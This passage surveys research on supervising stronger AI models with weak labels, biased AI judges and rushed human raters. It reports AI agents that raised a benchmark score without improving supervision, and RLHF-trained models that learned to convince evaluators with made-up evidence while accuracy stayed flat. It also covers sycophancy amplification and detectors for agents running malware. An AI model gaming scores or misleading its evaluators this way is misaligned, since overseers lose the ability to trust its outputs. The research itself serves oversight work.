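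In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a related case with real models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the team trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each set. Both large models then judged which copy gave better answers. A student's related judge is the model that wrote its training answers. The leakage score is how far the related judge's win rate for a student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives a student a win rate of 60% and the other gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

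The average score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models of the same generation from the same companies, and to 2.8% when they were older ones. The score was about zero when the team compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.3, so a shared source does not always produce a measurable bias.

These large models were more capable than their students, and the students learned to imitate whole texts. Much of the bias came from style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove that style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. When the large models only chose between two answers, which is closer to weak labelling, the score was 5.2%. Bias was lowest on mathematical questions. The experiment supports the general concern but does not measure how often a judge approves factual mistakes that a student learned from its supervisor.

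### Finding a judge with different mistakes

A judge from another developer should help, but the benefit may shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They grouped the models by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. A version of CAPA that ignores confidence showed the same trend.

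Kim and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion with 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even after accounting for whether the two models shared a developer.

Faulty answer keys could produce such a trend. If 5% of a test's official answers were wrong, two perfect models would both score 95% and have a CAPA of 1. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain much of the trend on MMLU-Pro, where even Llama-3.1-70B missed about half of the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for its estimation questions and found that key errors were not the main source of the overlap.

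Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*ρ*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so on those items unanimous agreement was no protection. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

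A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone were not enough to identify which one.

Researchers can use clean labels to measure and correct a judge's bias. Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons to measure how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its outputs than wrongly rejected them. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, but warning it about the bias did not help. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers, because the same judge can overrate one model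 and underrate another.

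## Human evaluators as the weak supervisor

In most of the experiments so far, a small model or a rule stood in for people who cannot fully check a stronger model's answers. Other studies use real people as evaluators. Developers commonly train chatbots on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

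### Raters who never see the correct answer

People who rate training data for difficult tasks rarely find out which of their ratings were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can tell a reliable AI assistant from an unreliable one without this feedback. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to defend.

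When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. Jones and colleagues treat these two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth was an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

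The questions were deliberately hard. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist a false argument. Nobody trained a model on these judgements. But if raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, their ratings carry no information about which answers are right, like labels with a 50% flip rate.

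### Approval and accuracy

Two measures show how far human ratings depart from the truth. The evaluators' false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they approve. The approval–accuracy gap is the share of all answers they approve minus the share that are right. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the share of right answers that evaluators reject, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − *a*)·*f* − *a*·*m*

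evaluator error rate = (1 − *a*)·*f* + *a*·*m*

Suppose evaluators rate 1,000 answers from a model before RLHF and 1,000 after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers approved, out of 600 | 480 | 480 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 400 | 120 | 240 |
| Approval | 60% | 72% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Approval–accuracy gap | 0 points | 12 points |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 60% |
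| Evaluator error rate | 24% | 36% |

A developer who looked only at approval would see a 12-point improvement, all of it from wrong answers. Errors can also cancel out in the gap. Before training, the evaluators rejected as many right answers as they approved wrong ones, so the gap is zero even though they misjudged 240 answers.

### Models that became more convincing but no more accurate

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both quantities with real evaluators on two tasks.

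In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question.

In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The ground truth was whether the program passed every test in a set that averaged 34 tests.

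The models had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the team trained one model with a reward model built from human ratings of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from users' preferences between chatbots. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

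| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluator error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. If accuracy stayed exactly the same, the two formulas above imply that nearly all the extra errors in programming were wrong programs that evaluators approved, and that about a third of the extra errors in the reading task with the task-specific reward were right answers that they rejected or were unsure about.

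The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply trying less hard. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. In the reading task, the trained models' made-up evidence was more convincing and their answers contained fewer contradictions.

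As a control, the team also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the harm.

#### A dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues present these results as a side effect of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs in the training set-up may explain much of the effect. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the student received only the first 482 tokens of each passage during training, which was too little to determine the answer in nearly nine cases out of ten. The reward model did not receive the passage. The student therefore could seldom learn to answer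 correctly, though it could still learn to give convincing answers.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70%, compared with about 50%, or chance level, in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the new prompt must also have mattered.

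The critics did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. The programming set-up also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that experiment. Wen and colleagues reply that shortening inputs is common, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

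The false-positive rates still measure how evaluators judged these particular models. But the reading experiments mainly show what happens when the reward cannot depend on the truth, and they provide little evidence about RLHF when the reward can depend on it. The programming result is better evidence of a general problem, although it comes from only ten evaluators and a reward that the researchers designed.

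*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of responses with the top evaluator rating rose to over 80% after RLHF, while unverified claims, weasel words and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common. However, it did not measure approval of wrong answers.

### Inheriting errors and searching for them

Like the models trained with faulty automatic checkers, a student trained with RLHF can find wrong answers that score highly and then produce more of them, whereas a student that imitates labels inherits only the errors in those labels.

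Suppose 60% of a student's answers are right, 35% are obviously wrong and 5% are wrong but convincing. Raters approve all but the obviously wrong ones, and the reward model scores the convincing wrong answers slightly above the right ones. A student that imitates the approved answers perfectly is wrong 5 times in 65, or about 8% of the time. Now suppose the developers instead draw several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-*N*:

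| Answers drawn | Right | Wrong but convincing | Approved by raters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 18.5% | 98.5% |
| 16 | 44.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 3.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

Moderate selection for evaluator approval helps because it removes obvious mistakes. Stronger selection favours convincing mistakes, so accuracy collapses while approval remains almost perfect, an effect researchers call overoptimisation.

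Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training has this effect. They study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In the ideal form of RLHF, the new probability of an answer is

new probability = old probability × e^(β·*r*) / *Z*

where *r* is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the optimisation and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. If sycophantic answers make up 5% of the total and score 1 point more than the rest, they make up 51% at β = 3.

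When rewards vary among sycophantic answers and among other answers, sycophancy increases exactly when the average of e^(β·*r*) is higher for the sycophantic ones. With weak optimisation, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards. With strong optimisation, a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can dominate the average of e^(β·*r*), so the student may become more sycophantic even if the reward model gives other answers a higher average reward. If the model never gives sycophantic answers before optimisation, optimisation won't introduce them.

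Shapira and colleagues trace the higher rewards to raters who favour answers that agree with the user. In their experiments, these differences in reward were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, but this requires knowing in advance which bias to correct.

### Rushed annotators and two ways to use their judgements

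In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) compared imitation with optimisation, using both small models and rushed people as supervisors. They started with supervised finetuning, in which the student imitates written answers, and then tried two ways to improve it by comparing pairs of answers.

One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. The other, their own method, uses the comparisons to repair the training data:

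1. Split the written answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it did not see.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the old one.
4. Replace a limited share of the old answers with new ones that the supervisor preferred.
5. Train a fresh student on the revised set, and repeat.

An error in step 3 can put a bad answer into the data, but the student only imitates the data and does not search for answers that would fool the supervisor. Replacing answers without comparisons made performance worse. Ye and colleagues argue that the data should improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. This also requires the new answers to be at least about as accurate as the old ones.

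When small models supplied both the written answers and the comparisons, students trained by imitation beat their supervisors on mathematics, database queries and instruction following. Training them further with DPO helped little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. A penalty for moving too far from the original student prevented overoptimisation, but it also prevented the large changes needed to correct mistakes the students had learned from their supervisors. Repairing the data worked better in all four settings. DPO improved the students when the comparisons were perfect, so the problem was how it used unreliable ones.

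In the human version, online workers answered 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each. Their answers were generally shorter than GPT-4's, and some misunderstood the instruction. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method called a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Comparisons took 30 to 60 seconds each. As before, repairing the data improved a 70-billion-parameter student faster than DPO did. With a weak penalty, DPO improved the student quickly and then stalled.

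Ye and colleagues suspect overoptimisation here too, but the human results most resembled their simulations with unreliable written answers but reliable comparisons. The workers hurried and wrote poor answers, but they could still recognise better ones. The clearest evidence that DPO amplifies a supervisor's errors therefore comes from the experiments with small models. GPT-4o judged the students in the human study, so its biases may have affected the scores.

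### Reward models whose accuracy hides the damage

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it correctly predicts which of two replies a person preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that this accuracy can stay almost the same while the reward model becomes much less useful.

Wu first asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain their choices. On four trials per person, Wu secretly swapped the replies, so the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but not that 91% of human labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation does not swap people's choices. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

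Wu then trained reward models on that dataset after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. The average score gap between preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly eliminated this difference, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Real raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

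In the last test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 replies, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen reply. The model trained with half its labels reversed selected replies that were no better than random ones, but its own score for them still rose as the number of replies grew. Adding replies can never lower the highest score among them, so a rising reward is not evidence that the answers are improving.

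### More time, more expertise and newer models

Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage, which would take most people about a quarter of an hour. Wen and colleagues' evaluators might have caught many more mistakes with more time, but the study did not test this. Ye and colleagues' workers could compare simple replies in under a minute, so the time evaluators need depends on the difficulty of the task. More time alone would not supply missing knowledge, however. The questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments were short, yet five minutes of discussion did not protect people from false arguments.

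Expertise does not remove the problem either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Errors from a model trained for the experts' approval might have been harder to spot. Wen and colleagues did not use novices either. They screened their evaluators for accuracy or careful work, but did not compare evaluators of different ability.

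The models in the 2024 study are old, and the result for the general reward model did not survive the switch to Llama 3.1 and the other changes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used answers from DeepSeek-R1, a later model that writes out its reasoning. High-school graduates judged its answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in science and mathematics. Half of the answers were wrong, and each group of 25 participants saw a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates for wrong answers follow from the study's other figures:

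| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In these figures, however, most of the increase in acceptance is for correct answers. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements, so its margin of error is about 10 points, and even the advantage of showing both sides could be due to chance. The high false-positive rate is more certain. People who could not solve the problems themselves accepted about half of the newer model's wrong answers, although nobody had trained the model on their approval.

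## Tests without trustworthy labels: distracting features, imbalance and unanswerable questions

Researchers need an answer key to count how many wrong answers people accept, and nobody has one for the tasks that most concern weak-to-strong researchers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods meant for such tasks. They built datasets with complications that ordinary benchmarks leave out: distracting features, training sets with few or no examples of one class, and questions without a right answer. No method performed reliably under any of these complications.

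The methods come from two families. Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels for questions people can answer, in the hope that the model will also improve on questions they can't. Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels and looks for labels that are consistent according to the model.

### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models easy questions with correct answers, such as high-school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. They measured success by the supervision gap recovered:

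(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training)

All three accuracies are measured on the hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Easy data can even be the better choice when hard questions are expensive to label or their labels contain more errors.

Like performance gap recovered (PGR), this measure is a ratio, so a high value can come from a small improvement.

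Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Models improved most on levels close to the one they were trained on, and training sometimes reduced their accuracy on much easier or harder questions.

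The two studies also define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, which Kordi and colleagues found only weakly related to how hard questions are for models. Questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model. Developers who cannot label the hard questions will probably have to rely on human judgements of difficulty, so they may not know how much harder those questions are for the model than the ones it was trained on.

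### Labels the model finds consistent

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model considers most likely, given the examples labelled so far.
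3. Repair contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both marked correct.
4. Keep the change if it improves the overall score. Otherwise, keep it only with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

The score adds up the log-probability of each label given all the others, multiplies the sum by a constant, and subtracts the number of contradictions.

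A model trained this way judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% with correct labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. At judging which of two chatbot replies was better, the method reached 68.0%, against 65.5% with labels from crowd workers. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with a reward model that used the method's labels, performed as well on average as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

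The same paper includes a task designed to make the method fail. The researchers imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and in every pair they marked the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one. They asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than guessing, because how it judges poems has nothing to do with the sun. Even fairly inaccurate weak labels could have pointed it towards the intended preference.

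*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that searching for coherent labels amounts to favouring those with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. This helps explain both outcomes, because correctness in school mathematics is a simple concept for a pretrained model, but one person's taste in poems is not.

The successes also depend on convenient datasets. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues took the model's first guesses, removed contradictions and trained on the result, which nearly matched training on correct labels for two of the tasks. They found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA could leak information, because it grouped answers by their correct labels. When they ran the original method on the chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%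 and then fell to about 46%, and stopping at the peak would have required correct labels.

### Why consistency does not identify the truth

An older method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses a linear probe on the model's internal numbers. It turns each question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and one in "no". Let *p* be the probability of truth that the probe gives to the first statement and *q* the probability it gives to the second. Training reduces

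[*p* − (1 − *q*)]² + [the smaller of *p* and *q*]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Together they reward answers that are consistent and confident.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this condition perfectly. For example, a probe can set *p* to 1 and *q* to 0 when the question contains the word "banana", and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero, even though the probe ignores whether the answer is right. As in Li and Cai's proof about unlabelled data, finding the truth requires something beyond the data.

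The proof shows only that such probes are possible. To test whether training would find them, the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The unsupervised methods had classified the unmarked reviews well, but their accuracy fell to chance on the marked ones. Two of them sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did CCS in many of its runs. Probes trained on correct labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews was still present.

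### Features more salient than the truth

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most salient in the model's internal activations. Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods with more realistic features, using Llama 3.1 models that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Some methods put examples in the prompt, including a "bootstrapped" method in which the model's own answers become the examples for its next round. Others used probes, including an easy-to-hard probe trained on simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

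In one task, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The team added a distracting feature to the prompt or to one of the solutions, chosen at random:

| Added feature | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---:|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | More than 10 points |
| Unusual punctuation | Less than 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Less than 2 points |

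These figures describe most, but not all, of the methods. The team suggests that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient feature, but it inferred salience from the results rather than measuring it separately. The opinion is also the only one of the three features that would normally count as evidence. A model that gives it some weight is making a reasonable inference, which fails here because the professor is right only half of the time.

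LIAR, a set of political statements checked by journalists, has separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions were combinations of probes, described below. Part of the difficulty may be that a model with 8 billion parameters often lacks the facts needed to judge whether a political claim is true, while the claim's leaning is clear from its wording.

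In a set of comments from news sites, every method used to find sexually explicit comments, except bootstrapped prompting, produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

#### What carries over to weak-to-strong training

Canavan and colleagues did not test finetuning or any weak-to-strong method, so none of these figures measures a student trained on weak labels. They note only that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to the unsupervised techniques they studied. This is a reason to suspect similar problems with OpenAI's auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers, but not with ordinary training on weak labels.

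Weak labels should give some protection against a distracting feature that is unrelated to them. A student that followed the professor's opinion would match only half of its labels, so training would push it away from that opinion. This protection disappears if the supervisor also follows the professor, because training on its labels then teaches the student to do the same. OpenAI's students learned to follow the supervisor's verdict in this way when the prompt included it.

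### Training sets with few or no bad examples

A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands will usually have many safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten commands from an AI agent. In some, the agent did an assigned task honestly, and in others it also downloaded and ran dummy malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set.

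Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that calls every sequence safe is right 99% of the time on a set that is 99% safe. The team instead used AUROC (also called AUC), which measures how often a method ranks a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one, where guessing scores 0.5.

With training sets that were 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe never used the command sequences for training, so their imbalance could not affect it, and it reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. With the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 from a balanced training set.

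Unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, a post about the work, attributes this partly to distracting features such as sequence length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so sorting them by length would barely separate the two. The dataset also contains a possible shortcut, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector could gain some accuracy by recognising that model's style.

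A detector with an AUROC of 0.87 can still raise many false alarms. It could, for example, catch 60% of malicious sequences and flag 10% of safe ones. If 1% of 10,000 sequences were malicious, it would then flag 60 malicious sequences and 990 safe ones.

Imbalance did less damage than expected on mathematics. To prepare data for the probes, the team presents each claim with a "yes" and with a "no", then subtracts from each version the average internal numbers for its ending. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "yes" version is false and every "no" version is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. Yet CCS and a similar unsupervised probe worked at least as well as with balanced data when all the training solutions were wrong, though they did much worse when all were right. The reason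 for this asymmetry is unclear, so a developer could not safely predict how imbalance would affect a new task.

### Questions without a right answer

The third dataset combined solutions to math problems with political claims about what should be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in the middle to political claims. Calibration error cannot test this because it compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, and accuracy is undefined for claims without a correct answer.

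Canavan and colleagues instead compare how widely the scores spread. Let *G* be the variance of the scores on mathematics, *P* the variance on political claims, and *d* the difference between the two average scores. Their measure is

relative confidence = ½·*G* / (½·*G* + ½·*P* + ¼·*d*²)

If the scores have the same distribution on both kinds of question, *G* equals *P*, *d* is zero and the result is 50%. If the political scores all equal the average mathematics score, both *P* and *d* are zero and the result is 100%.

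Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%. When the two averages are equal, a relative confidence below 60% means that the variance on political claims was more than two thirds of the variance on mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Relative confidence can also be low when a method doesn't favour any political claim over another. Suppose it gives them all the same score, so *P* is zero, but that score is far from the average for mathematics. With *G* at 1 and *d* at 2, relative confidence is only 33%. CCS failed partly in this way, by learning to separate mathematics from politics. The team acknowledges that mixing such different questions is unrealistic and made this failure easier. A developer should therefore look at the distributions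 of scores as well as the single figure.

### Combining methods

The team tried two ways to make the methods more robust. First, they trained a probe simultaneously with the CCS loss on the hard questions and correct labels on the easy ones. Second, they combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them followed the truth. They weighted each probe by either its agreement with the rest or its AUROC on the easy questions.

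Both approaches sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Combinations of probes avoided the political distraction on LIAR but could not separate explicitness from toxicity in the news comments. Rescaling the probes so that none would dominate the combination worsened results on the mathematics problems that included the professor's opinion.

Weighting probes by agreement has the same weakness as a vote among similar judges. If most of the probes follow the distracting feature, the combined answer will too. Weighting them by their accuracy on easy questions avoids this when the feature doesn't help predict the answers to those questions. But it cannot separate the truth from what people believe, because people are usually right on easy questions. A probe that predicts human opinion would receive a high weight and then repeat human mistakes on the hard questions.

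### Silent failure

Suppose two student models are tested on 1,000 questions for which people know the correct answers. One has learned to give the true answer, and the other has learned to give the answer a well-informed person would give. If such a person is right on 980 of the questions, the second model scores 98%. Its developers then use it on harder questions, on which that person is right only 60% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 60%, but nobody can see the drop without correct answers. Comparing its answers with human judgements would even make it look better than the first model.

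Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The developers could test the method only on other tasks, and might not discover that it was inadequate until it had failed badly. Benchmarks with balanced classes, clear answers and no strong distractions make silent failures more likely because almost any reasonable method does well on them.

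Some known remedies require the very labels that are missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a way to fit a probe for truth, but the method needs labelled examples of deception. A developer monitoring a model may have no such examples if nobody has yet caught it deceiving anyone.

### Planting a known distractor

The experiments with "Banana" and the professor also provide a measurement technique:

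1. Choose a feature that has no bearing on the correct answer and assign it to the inputs at random.
2. Run the method on the marked inputs, and again on unmarked copies.
3. Compare the method's answers with the planted feature and, where possible, with the correct answers.

Suppose a method is right on 80% of unmarked questions with two possible answers. After the researchers add a professor who endorses one answer at random, it simply follows the professor on a share *s* of the questions and answers the rest as before. Then

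accuracy = *s*/2 + 0.8·(1 − *s*)

agreement with the professor = (1 + *s*)/2

If *s* is 0.4, accuracy falls to 68% and agreement is 70%. Agreement well above 50% shows that the model is using the professor's opinion, whereas a fall in accuracy alone could mean that the extra text confused the model.

Computing this agreement doesn't require clean labels, so a developer could plant a distractor directly in the task for which nobody knows the answers. In weak-to-strong training, the developer could also measure how closely the supervisor's labels follow the planted feature and whether the student follows it more or less closely than those labels do.

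One training run may not be enough to test a method. Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts in which a character called Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one. All the probes were trained on the same data with the same loss, and differed only in their random starting values.

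It can also be hard to tell which feature a method has found. In another experiment, the prompt stated whether Alice thought a review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word for her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

The technique tests only for distractors that a developer thinks of. A student may ignore a planted professor and still follow a mistaken belief that its developers share and so would not think to plant. Canavan and colleagues similarly warn that real tasks may pose problems that their datasets do not contain.

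## Automated researchers optimising a single score: Anthropic's 2026 experiment

People who develop training methods usually try many variations and keep the ones that score best. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues had AI agents do this search to maximise a single score, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The agents' best method reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two human researchers had tuned. The agents also found ways to raise the score without improving supervision.

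### The search

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. OpenAI's student models had learned this task poorly from weak labels. Half of the test sources also supplied the training data, and the other half were separate benchmarks, so the score included an out-of-distribution test.

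Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published approaches: ordinary training on the weak labels, training on the supervisor's most confident labels, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best approach reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated environment where it could write code and train models. The agents shared their findings on a forum. The sandboxes contained no correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR, and it could do this as often as it liked. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

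Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. The comparison with the two human researchers is uneven because they only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working hours.

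The students trained without clean labels, but the search depended on them because the server used the correct answers to compute each score. For tasks that people cannot check, a method found this way is useful only if it also works on tasks it was not tuned on.

### Correcting the supervisor's labels

One of the discovered methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the supervisor is likely to err and computes corrected labels:

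1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Use several wordings and both orders of the replies, and record how strongly it favours one reply each time.
2. Describe each pair of replies by a few numbers: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
3. Fit a model of the supervisor's errors, in which its chance of being right depends on these numbers. Without correct labels, the method chooses the error model that makes the observed weak labels most probable.
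4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the strong model's preference with the weak label. The result is a corrected probability that each reply is the better one.
5. Train the student on the corrected probabilities, then use its predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's errors and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

Suppose the supervisor prefers reply B. The corrected label depends on how strongly the untrained strong model prefers A and how reliable the supervisor seems to be on such pairs:

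| Strong model's probability for A | Supervisor's estimated accuracy | Corrected probability for A |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 60% | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 0.21 |
| 0.52 | 60% | 0.42 |

In the first row, the strong model's preference outweighs an unreliable label, so the corrected label favours A. In the second, the supervisor is reliable enough for its label to stand. In the third, the label stands because the strong model has almost no preference.

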